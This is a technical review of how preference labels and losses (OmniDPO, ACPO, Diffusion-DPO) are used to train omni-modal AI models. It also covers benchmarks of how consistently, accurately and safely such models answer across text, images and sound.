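The procedure assumes that an answer written with the description is better, and no person chooses between the answers. If Qwen2-Audio mistakes a lawnmower for a motorbike, the preferred answer may contain the mistake. If the soundtrack is only background music, the two answers may be equally good, in which case the pair should have been labelled a tie.

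The other pairs keep the answer the same and change the input. The researchers add random noise to the video frames in one copy of the input and to the sound in another. They rank the preferred answer with the intact input above the same answer with a noisy input. The full dataset has 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos, an average of about 8.5 per video, so it is less varied than the number of pairs suggests.

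The training loss adds two terms to the ordinary DPO loss, one for the picture and one for the sound:

loss = DPO loss + λ_V × picture loss + λ_A × sound loss

sound loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio of the answer with intact sound − log-ratio of the answer with noisy sound])

The picture loss has the same form but uses noisy frames instead of noisy sound. The log-ratios are those of DPO, and the policy and the reference policy receive the same input. Chen and colleagues set both weights, λ_V and λ_A, to 1 and β to 0.1.

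### Comparing inputs instead of responses

Pairs with a noisy input contain the same answer on both sides, so they aren't preferences in the usual sense. They train the model to give a good answer a higher probability when the evidence for it is clear.

Like the DPO loss, the sound loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, when both log-ratios are 0. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer with intact sound and halves it with noisy sound. The log-ratios become about 0.69 and −0.69, and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would fall by the same amount if the probability with intact sound didn't change and the probability with noisy sound dropped to a quarter of its starting value. Training can therefore lower this part of the loss by making the model less confident when the sound is noisy, without improving its answers when the sound is intact.

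These pairs also lack the mathematical justification that DPO has for ordinary pairs. In DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels because both responses share a prompt. Intact and noisy inputs are different prompts, so the term doesn't cancel, but OmniDPO's loss leaves it out. The loss has the same form as DPO's but doesn't follow from the Bradley–Terry model in the same way, so its justification depends on experiments.

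### Fewer invented sounds, or fewer answers of "yes"?

AVHBench is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about either the picture or the sound in a video, where the other can mislead the model. The table shows results on the questions about sound. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with the accuracy figures if the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

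| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" when the sound is present (%) | "Yes" when it is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 67.6 | 98.8 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | DPO | 68.7 | 94.0 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | OmniDPO | 77.5 | 94.9 | 40 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | None | 72.8 | 78.6 | 33 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | DPO | 74.7 | 78.9 | 29 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | OmniDPO | 76.7 | 80.7 | 27 |

Qwen2.5-Omni originally answered "yes" to nearly everything, including almost two-thirds of the questions about absent sounds. OmniDPO reduced that share to 40%, while ordinary DPO on the answer pairs made much less difference.

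Some of this gain comes from answering "yes" less often, which would raise accuracy even if the model were no better at detecting sounds. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as someone distinguishes present from absent sounds more reliably. For Qwen2.5-Omni, d′ is about 1.9 both before and after OmniDPO. The measure is imprecise when a model says "yes" to 99% of the sounds that are present, but it gives no sign that the model became better at detecting sound. For questions about the picture, d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.1, and for MiniCPM on questions about sound, it rose from 1.2 to 1.5. OmniDPO therefore did more than make the models say "yes" less often.

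Chen and colleagues also tested OmniDPO on CMM, a benchmark that asks about one thing that is in each input and one that isn't. Averaged over the six parts of the test, Qwen2.5-Omni correctly rejected 70.8% of the absent things before training (the paper prints 70.2%), 73.3% after ordinary DPO and 74.7% after OmniDPO. Ordinary DPO achieved more than half of the improvement. It did slightly better than OmniDPO when the picture misled the model about the sound, at 66.0% against 63.5%. This gap could be chance, because the scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests only about 200 questions of each kind. Neither method helped much when the sound misled the model about the picture. On that part, Qwen2.5-Omni still rejected only 41.5% of absent objects after OmniDPO.

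Using only one of the two extra losses could worsen performance on the other modality. With the picture loss alone, the rate at which Qwen2.5-Omni rejected absent things fell from 78.0% to 63.0% on CMM's questions about audio and language, and from 90.5% to 66.0% on those that combine picture, sound and language. With the sound loss alone, it fell from 86.5% to 82.5% on questions about pictures and language. With the full loss, it rose on all three. The drops are negative transfer, and are much larger than those that Jin and colleagues or Kong and colleagues found when they mixed modalities in a reward model. Perhaps rewarding confidence whenever the picture is clear makes the model rely more on the picture, even for questions about sound.

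Training a model to use its input can't help much if the model can't interpret that input. Chen and colleagues describe a map question that both the original model and the trained one got wrong, apparently because roads on the map looked like rivers.

### Swapping the soundtrack

Baid and colleagues object that noise doesn't break the link between picture and sound, since a noisy recording of a siren still fits a video of a police car. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO), replaces the soundtrack with one from another video, so that the picture no longer predicts the sound.

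Baid and colleagues start from 5,000 captioned videos and use GPT-5 to split each caption into one sentence about what the video shows and another about what the soundtrack contains. They then combine the picture from one video with the sound from another, so that a model can describe the sound correctly only by listening. For example, a clip might show frogs in a pond while a woman speaks and a cat meows. They build two kinds of pair from these clips and train on them together with OmniDPO's pairs.

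| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDPO, answers | Answer written with a description of the sound | Answer written from the picture alone | The response |
| OmniDPO, noise | Good answer with intact input | Same answer with noisy picture or sound | The input |
| ACPO, attribution | "A woman speaks and a cat meows", with A's picture and B's sound | "Frogs sit in a pond", with the same clip | The response |
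| ACPO, sensitivity | A's full caption with A's own sound | Same caption with B's sound | The input |

Attribution pairs use a prompt to describe the sound, so the rejected answer, though a true description of the picture, doesn't answer the question. Sensitivity pairs use a prompt to describe both picture and sound, so changing the soundtrack makes the caption partly false. The label is therefore easier to defend than one for a noisy input, where the answer usually remains correct.

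Baid and colleagues trained only one part of Video-LLaMA2, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about video and sound: the layer that passes audio information to the language model. Training took about three hours on one processor. The table compares ACPO with other ways of training the same layer. The CMM columns cover questions about sound where the picture can mislead. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely descriptions of the sound in clips with swapped soundtracks match reference descriptions.

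| Training | AVHBench sound questions, accuracy (%) | CMM, present sounds detected (%) | CMM, absent sounds rejected (%) | Caption score, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 82.0 | 64.5 | 13.1 |
| Copying captions | 76.2 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 82.5 | 72.0 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 79.9 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 30.6 |

On CMM, OmniDPO rejected more absent sounds than DPO but missed more real ones, and both had an overall accuracy of 77.3%. ACPO did better than OmniDPO on both measures and reached 81.3% overall. Across all of AVHBench's yes-or-no questions, though, ACPO led OmniDPO by only 0.2 points (78.8% against 78.6%).

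The largest difference is in the captions, but that test closely resembles ACPO's training, which included describing the sound in clips with swapped soundtracks. The other methods' training did not, so some of ACPO's lead may come from learning what kind of sentence scores well. An AI model also wrote the reference descriptions from the original captions and recordings. Baid and colleagues checked a tenth of them by hand and found that 95% of those were accurate.

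The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OmniDPO. Chen and colleagues trained every parameter of their models, while Baid and colleagues' version of OmniDPO trained only the audio layer. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the only model that both groups trained with their own methods, OmniDPO raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions from 67.6% to 77.5%, and ACPO raised it from 66.7% to 69.3%. Part of that gap must come from how much of the model each group trained, so it doesn't show that noise works better than swapping. But it means ACPO's lead on Video-LLaMA2 may not hold elsewhere.

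An experiment in ACPO provides better evidence for swapping. When Baid and colleagues trained on attribution pairs alone and kept the original soundtracks, accuracy was lower than with either kind of swap. This fits the police car example, since the model can still guess the preferred answer from the picture when the soundtrack is unchanged.

Attribution pairs worked best when the new soundtrack was very different from what the picture suggested, and sensitivity pairs when it was similar, probably because in the second case the model had to detect a small mismatch. But training on sensitivity pairs alone made the model worse at questions about the picture, so it had begun to rely too much on the sound. One caption from the full method described a package with a sandwich as "crumpling plastic". The model also missed the brief clink of a coin under speech, as all the other versions did.

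### Voting on which modalities to use

A model that can produce several modalities also has to decide which ones to use. A question about the South African president needs only text, while a request to explain birdsong is better answered with a recording as well. A preference pair could compare a written answer with one that includes a recording, but if the recording were poor, the label would reflect both whether to include a recording and how good this one was.

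Ji and colleagues separate these judgements in eval-anything, a benchmark for models that accept and produce several modalities. They showed text instructions to 25 annotators and asked which combination of modalities the answer should use. Each label is a share of votes, so it records disagreement that would be lost if only the winning combination were kept. These shares are rough, because if 60% of 25 people choose a combination, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way.

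The votes feed into a score for the whole answer. For text and a picture, the formula is

½ × α × (S_T + S_V) × S_TV

Here α depends on the votes for the chosen combination. S_T and S_V are scores from 0 to 10 for how well the text and the picture follow the instruction, and S_TV is a score for how well the two fit together. The benchmark adds up the results for text and picture, text and sound, and picture and sound. If a model produces all three, α for each pair is a third of the vote share for that combination.

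GPT-4o's published scores show how the formula works. Its text scored 9.51, its pictures 9.70 and its sound 6.64. The average for text and pictures, 9.61, times their fit of 0.51 gives 4.90. The other two pairs give 4.52 and 5.47, for a total of 14.9. Multiplying this by its selection score of 0.266 gives 3.96 out of 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.05, and about two-thirds of GPT-4o's lead came from a better choice of modalities. Because the total is multiplied by the selection score, good text and pictures can't make up for a combination that few people wanted.

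As printed, the formula has terms only for pairs of modalities, so an answer in text alone would apparently score zero, even where people wanted only text. Ji and colleagues report that models tended to produce either text alone, which left out useful information, or every available modality, which was redundant.

None of the seven 2024 models tested could produce every modality itself, so they all used the same outside image and audio generators. This may be why their picture scores were so similar, between 9.30 and 9.70. The benchmark therefore mostly measured the text models' writing and their decisions about when to call a generator. A model that produces every modality itself could fail in other ways.

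### Judging whether the parts fit together

The fit scores come from a judge model. Ji and colleagues used AI agents and generators to make answers that combine text, pictures, video and sound, and had people compare them by how well the modalities worked together. They trained the judge on 5,000 of these preferences. It agreed with people 66.4% of the time, which Ji and colleagues describe as similar to how often people agreed with each other in related work.

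If the task was a choice between two answers, the judge was wrong about a third of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. That error rate is acceptable for comparing averages over many answers, but not for deciding which of two answers has parts that fit together better. The judge gave all seven models between 0.65 and 0.70 for the fit between picture and sound, while its scores for text and picture ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. The picture and sound scores may be so close because of the shared generators, or because the judge had trouble telling good matches from bad ones.

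Eval-anything also tests understanding of combined inputs, with 164 questions that each need text, a picture or video, and sound. In one, a person looks frightened and a dog barks on the soundtrack. Such a scene can have several reasonable explanations, so Ji and colleagues collected answers from ten people and extracted the key terms that a good answer should take from each modality. GPT-4 then used these to score models from 1 to 10. The key terms make the score more informative, since a model that mentions the fear but not the dog probably did not use the sound.

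### Labels on turns and on whole conversations

A mixed answer is often one step in a longer exchange. A user might ask for a picture of a vase, then ask the model to move the vase to the left. Whether the second picture is good depends on the first. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains 32,459 sets of human preference judgements on such conversations, made at two levels. It covers text and images but not audio or video.

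| Level | What annotators judged |
|---|---|
| One turn | Match between text and image, image quality, coherence with the conversation so far, text quality |
| Whole conversation | Awareness of context, helpfulness and completeness, recognition of crucial steps, match between text and images, consistent style |

Human annotators gave scores, compared responses and wrote critiques with suggested changes. AI agents wrote the follow-up questions and answers, starting from 15,604 opening questions and using tools to create, edit or find images. At each turn, the system kept one to three follow-up questions and two to four answers to each, so every conversation could branch.

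Branching works well for comparing single turns because the candidate answers share the same history. Whole conversations are harder to compare because two branches may contain different follow-up questions, and one could seem better only because its questions were easier.

Scores for different qualities weren't fully independent, with correlations of up to 0.81 between image quality and the match between text and image. In the InterMT paper, Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people need to perceive each modality clearly before they can judge the combination. Another explanation is that annotators who liked a picture also scored it generously for matching the text. If so, the nine scores contain less information than nine independent judgements would.

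Chen and colleagues trained judge models on preferences about single turns and about whole conversations, and found that the single-turn judgements were more effective training data. However, judges trained on whole conversations were better at predicting preferences about turns than judges trained on turns were at predicting preferences about whole conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person's preference about a whole conversation is more stable, while a preference about a turn depends on the moment. Training on more turns also helped a judge predict preferences about later turns, although the benefit shrank as the conversation went on.

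General-purpose models were poor substitutes for these annotators. InterMT tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and their average accuracy at choosing the better response was between 50% and 55%, barely better than guessing. Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably help. InterMT concludes that models judge single turns better than whole conversations. Their scores did match human scores more closely for single turns, but when choosing between responses, half of the ten runs did better on whole conversations. The models were much better at identifying a conversation's crucial steps, scoring 4.38 out of 5, close to human performance.

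*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) also tests reward models on sequences that mix text and images. Hu and colleagues call these models "omni" reward models, but neither this benchmark nor InterMT covers sound. The benchmark by Jin and colleagues includes sound, but it tests each task separately and leaves out answers that mix text and images.

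## Does the label format make a single model behave consistently?

Someone might type a question about the South African president, say it aloud, or send a photo of it on a whiteboard. A consistent model would answer about equally well each time, and if it refused a dangerous request in one form, it would refuse it in every form. Consistency is a large part of the reason for aligning one omni-modal model instead of several models.

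A model that names the wrong president all three times it is asked is perfectly consistent, so a consistency test also has to measure accuracy or safety.

### The same question in a different form

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer consistently across text and images. They gave 15 models each question as ordinary text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. A model was consistent on a question if it gave the same answer all three times. The main results count only questions whose text the model could copy out correctly, so misread letters can't explain the differences.

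GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, at 90.7%, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny the least, at 6.6%. Very low scores partly reflect guessing, since the weakest models couldn't answer many of the questions in any form. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it solved in another.

Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary error unrelated to the question's form. On a set of newly written equations, GPT-5-mini was right 98.7% of the time in text, 97.3% in pictures and 95.3% in the mixed form. If its mistakes in the three forms were unrelated, it would get all three right 91.5% of the time, which is close to its measured consistency of 91.9%, so it apparently missed different questions in each form. Making such a model more accurate would also make it more consistent, even without training aimed at consistency. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a real gap between forms, scoring 87.2% in text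 and 75.2% in pictures.

For sound, the best comparison is *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It presents each of 10,220 multiple-choice questions in six ways, varying whether the question and the answer options use text, pictures or video, or sound. For example, a model might be given a recording of a dog barking and choose the matching picture, or be given the picture and choose the matching sound. The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing gives 25%.

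| Question → answer options | Qwen2.5-Omni | EchoInk-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 76.3 | 77.6 | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| Text → vision | 59.6 | 60.9 | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| Sound → text | 62.0 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → sound | 55.4 | 56.4 | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision → sound | 50.5 | 49.9 | 60.8 | 86.4 |
| Sound → vision | 48.0 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 91.5 |
| Standard deviation | 10.1 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 3.0 |

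Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 18 points lower when it heard the subject of the question than when it saw it. People scored only about three points lower, so the recordings contained enough information to answer. Wang and colleagues report a 49-point gap between text and sound for Gemini, but that figure is the sum of two differences, which average about 24 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

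### What makes the answers diverge

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, studied the source of such disagreements in three omni-modal models. They used *XModBench* questions that had both an audio and an image version. For each version, they recorded the model's internal state as it chose A, B, C or D, and trained a simple classifier to predict the choice from that state. The classifier needed only three directions in the model's high-dimensional state space.

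They then took questions on which the two versions agreed and pushed the model's internal state along those directions. The answers began to differ when they pushed it for only one modality, but mostly still agreed when they applied the same push to both, even where the answers changed.

Two other directions predicted whether the answers would differ, but pushing along them had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. An internal signal that predicts disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily cause it, and training that removes the signal might not remove the disagreement.

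Cho and Park edited the models' internal states rather than training them on preferences, but their result suggests one way that preference training could make a model less consistent. If the data contain only typed prompts, training may shift the model's answers to typed questions but not to spoken ones.

### The same refusals

Safety training could easily have this effect, because most of its data is text. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, using text, images, video, speech and combinations of them. Before judging a response, they checked that the model could describe the input, because a model that couldn't understand speech would otherwise look very safe on spoken requests.

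Five AI models judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was a refusal, and people reviewed the three-to-two votes. On a sample of 500 responses, the AI majority agreed with people about harmfulness 89.6% of the time.

The safety score for each form combines the share of harmful responses, h, with the share of refusals, r:

safety = (1 − h) × (1 + 0.5r) / 1.5

The consistency score depends on how much the safety score varies across the 24 forms, where σ is the standard deviation:

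consistency = e^(−5σ)

A standard deviation of 0.04 gives a consistency score of 0.82, and one of 0.16 gives 0.45. The table covers seven of the eleven models tested and shows the percentage of understood requests that led to a harmful response.

| Model | One modality | Text with an image, video or audio | Text and audio with an image or video | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 0.82 |
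| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 0.72 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 XXL | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 0.83 |

VITA-1.5 was among the safest models when the request used one modality, but it gave harmful responses to more than a third of the requests that combined modalities. Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency score because it was unsafe in every form of request.

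Gemini 3 Pro's consistency score may be too high. The paper gives it a safety score of 0.75 on requests that combine text, audio and an image or video, but the published rates and formula give about 0.64.

The benchmark would also give perfect safety and consistency scores to a model that refused every request, including harmless ones. A fuller test would include harmless questions in every form and check that the model answers them.

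*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with a different set of requests. The omni-modal models tested refused about 97% of harmful requests in a single modality but fewer than 80% of those that combined modalities. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to combining modalities, since the content was the same. But in the combined versions no single input contained the whole request, so the model also had to put the pieces together. Splitting a typed request in two would help show how much of the drop comes from this extra step.

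Researchers raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2% without using any preference labels. They found an internal pattern that is strong when the model refuses and weaker when a request combines input types, then trained small added modules to strengthen it. They report that the model still responded normally to harmless requests. More consistent refusals therefore don't necessarily require a better label format.

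### One label, two losses

Even if every modality uses the same label format, the labels may affect parts of the model differently. DPO can get the probabilities it needs directly from a model that generates discrete tokens, whether the tokens represent words, sounds or parts of a picture. An and colleagues list 15 models that combine understanding and generation in a single network, and nine of them use discrete tokens for all their modalities.

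Diffusion models need a substitute. During training, a diffusion model receives a picture with random noise added and predicts what the noise was. The denoising error, E, is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. A model that finds a picture probable generally has a low error on it, so Diffusion-DPO uses errors in place of log-probabilities:

loss = −log sigmoid(−k × [(E_A − E_A,ref) − (E_B − E_B,ref)])

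A is the preferred picture and B is the rejected one. E_A and E_B are the policy's errors on noisy versions of these pictures, and E_A,ref and E_B,ref are the reference model's errors on the same noisy versions. Each training step picks a noise level at random. The factor k combines DPO's β with the number of noise levels and a weight for the chosen level.

Suppose all four errors start at 0.50, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training then lowers the policy's error on A to 0.48 and raises its error on B to 0.51. The bracket equals −0.03, and with k at 20 the loss falls to 0.44. But the loss would fall by the same amount if the error on A rose to 0.52 and the error on B rose to 0.55, even though the model would have become worse at the picture people preferred. Text DPO has the same weakness.

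An omni-modal model that writes text as tokens and draws pictures by diffusion would use both losses. The label "A is better" is stored the same way for both kinds of output, but how far it moves the model depends on β for text and on k for pictures. The picture loss also has extra randomness, because each step measures the error at only one noise level. A developer therefore has to tune the strength of the labels separately for each kind of output. Rao and Rachuri had a similar problem, with gradients of very different sizes for answers and pictures.

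Richer labels don't solve this problem. An annotator could label both a paragraph and a picture "much better", and the developer would still have to decide what that label means in each loss.

### What developers do

Developers of omni-modal models describe fairly simple preference training. The table shows the labels and losses they report for it.

| Model | Outputs compared | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
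| M2-omni | Responses in understanding and generation tasks | Preferred and rejected | DPO plus instruction training |
| Qwen3-Omni | Generated speech | Preferred and rejected | DPO |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Text answers to visual questions | Correct or incorrect | DPO plus a loss on single answers |

M2-omni, from Ant Group, accepts all four modalities and can reply with text, speech and pictures. Guo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *M2-omni*, say that after instruction training its responses were often too short, badly formatted or hallucinated. They therefore added a final stage that covers all the modalities, with the loss

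loss = DPO loss + 0.3 × instruction loss

The instruction loss trains the model to copy good responses, including the preferred response from each pair, which should help keep the preferred response from becoming less probable. The researchers also updated only 5% of the language model's weights so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned earlier.

For pictures, M2-omni writes a caption and passes it to Stable Diffusion, a separate image generator. DPO needs no denoising error because the caption is text. Preference training could teach M2-omni to write better captions, but it can't improve how Stable Diffusion renders them. For speech, M2-omni predicts the audio tokens itself, so DPO can change them directly.

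Alibaba's Qwen models have a Thinker, which writes the text of the reply, and a Talker, which turns it into speech. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the Talker. The third uses DPO on preference pairs built from speech in many languages, to make the Talker's speech more stable and help it handle more languages. Qwen3.5-Omni keeps this division, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

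The Talker controls how a reply sounds, while the Thinker determines what it says and whether to refuse. Preference pairs about pronunciation could therefore make the Talker much more pleasant to listen to without making the Thinker any more likely to answer a spoken question the same way as a typed one.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni accepts all four modalities but replies only in text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), its preference training used answers to visual questions. The developers sampled several answers to each question and marked them as correct or incorrect, so the labels reflect correctness more than taste. The loss combines DPO, which compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, with a second part that classifies each answer separately as good or bad.

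A later stage of Nemotron's reinforcement learning added audio, using about 120,000 prompts that mixed images, video, audio and text. The rewards came from fixed rules. Multiple-choice questions made up 34% of the tasks, text matching 31%, mathematics 26%, clicking on the right part of a screen 6% and speech recognition 3%. For speech recognition, the reward was one minus the share of words the model got wrong.

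About 4,000 prompts in that stage were unanswerable or had mismatched inputs, to teach the model to abstain when it lacked evidence. This could make a model more consistent, since it would abstain instead of guessing when it can't hear something clearly. But *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* measures the result with separate tests for each modality, which can't show whether the same question gets the same answer in every modality.

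Preference training in all three models uses labels that mark responses as better or worse, or as right or wrong. The losses in these recipes don't use grades, critiques or rubrics, though these may help annotators or judges produce the labels.

### Choosing among answers without training the policy

Best-of-N selection applies preference labels without changing the policy. Kong and colleagues used Omni-RRM, the rubric-based judge, to choose among several answers from the same model, and report that this improved various models' results.

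Omni-RRM compares two answers at a time, so choosing among five takes four comparisons in a knockout or ten if it compares every pair. These choices are also likely to be harder than those in its training data. The teachers' scores differed by less than two points out of ten in only 28% of the training pairs, and answers sampled from one policy will often be closer than that.

In principle, this kind of selection could make refusals more consistent. Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request 97% of the time in text and 75% of the time in a combined form. If it writes five independent answers to the combined form, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is a refusal. A perfect judge would pick the refusal and almost close the gap.

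The judge also has to recognise that the combined request is harmful. An omni-modal judge may share the policy's weakness, because it has to interpret the same picture and recording. If it misses what the picture adds and approves a dangerous answer, selection would not correct that weakness. Omni-RRM is also less accurate on spoken prompts than on video, so choosing the best answer could improve some modalities more than others and make the model's quality less even.

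Kong and colleagues trained one judge for all modalities partly to get "consistently calibrated preference signals". Their accuracy tests measure how often the judge picks the right answer within each modality. To test consistency, they could have the judge choose between the same two answers twice, once with the question typed and once with it spoken, and count how often its choice changed.

### One model and four safety datasets

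The most useful evidence on training data and consistency comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained copies of one omni-modal model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on four existing safety datasets. Two contain only text, and two contain images with text. Three use preference pairs with DPO, while the fourth, VLGuard, uses ideal answers for the model to copy.

The table shows the percentage of understood requests that led to harmful responses. The last column gives consistency scores calculated with Pan and colleagues' formula from their safety scores for these four forms, so it isn't comparable with the scores for all 24.

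| Training data | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 | 0.39 |
| HH-Harmless: text, pairs | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 0.44 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: text, pairs | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 0.40 |
| VLGuard: images and text, ideal answers | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 0.67 |
| SPA-VL: images and text, pairs | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 0.68 |

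Text-only data made the model safer in every form but hardly more consistent. The two datasets with images made it much more consistent, by almost the same amount, even though one uses ideal answers and the other preference pairs. On this evidence, consistency depends far more on which modalities the data cover than on which of these two formats the labels use.

The image datasets also made the model safer on spoken requests, although neither contains audio. This agrees with the signs of transfer between modalities in reward models. The model still did worst when a request combined an image, audio and text.

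The model refused 72% of harmful requests with images after training on VLGuard, compared with 54% after training on SPA-VL. The shares of harmful responses were similar, so the model trained on SPA-VL must have given more responses that were neither harmful nor a clear refusal. VLGuard's ideal answers may teach refusal more directly, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the difference might have nothing to do with the label format.

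The two text datasets both use preference pairs, yet their results on requests with images differ by ten points. Since datasets with the same format can differ that much, a small gap between datasets with different formats doesn't show that format is unimportant. The experiment also includes no grades, critiques or rubrics.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether converting the data into other modalities would solve the problem. They made four versions each of HH-Harmless and VLGuard: text, text with images, text with audio, and all three together. They trained a separate copy of the model on each version and tested it on requests in the same form. These copies did only slightly better than copies trained on the original data, and the improvement over the untrained model was smallest for requests that combined all three modalities. A developer may therefore need more data for combined inputs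 than for text, whatever format the labels use.

Post-training can also make a model less consistent. In the *XModBench* table, EchoInk-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with additional reinforcement learning, had slightly higher average accuracy than the original (59.2% against 58.6%), but its scores varied more across the six arrangements. It improved on all four that included text and got worse on both that matched sound with vision. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra training data, which focused on spoken instructions, made the model lose some of what it had learned from conversations that mixed modalities. They compared finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

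To test the effect of label format directly, researchers would train several copies of one omni-modal model on the same prompts and responses in every modality, changing only the labels. One copy would learn from binary labels, and others from grades, critiques or rubric scores for the same pairs. The researchers would repeat each training run several times, then ask every copy the same questions in every modality, including harmless ones.

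None of the experiments above isolates the effect of label format on one model's consistency across modalities. Ji and colleagues compared critiques with ordinary pairs, but they used separate models for different tasks and didn't ask the same question in several modalities. Pan and colleagues measured one model across modalities, but changed the prompts and responses along with the labels. An experiment that combines the two designs should also allow the same annotation time for each format. Annotators who write only binary labels could use the time they save to label the mixed-modality inputs on which current models do worst.
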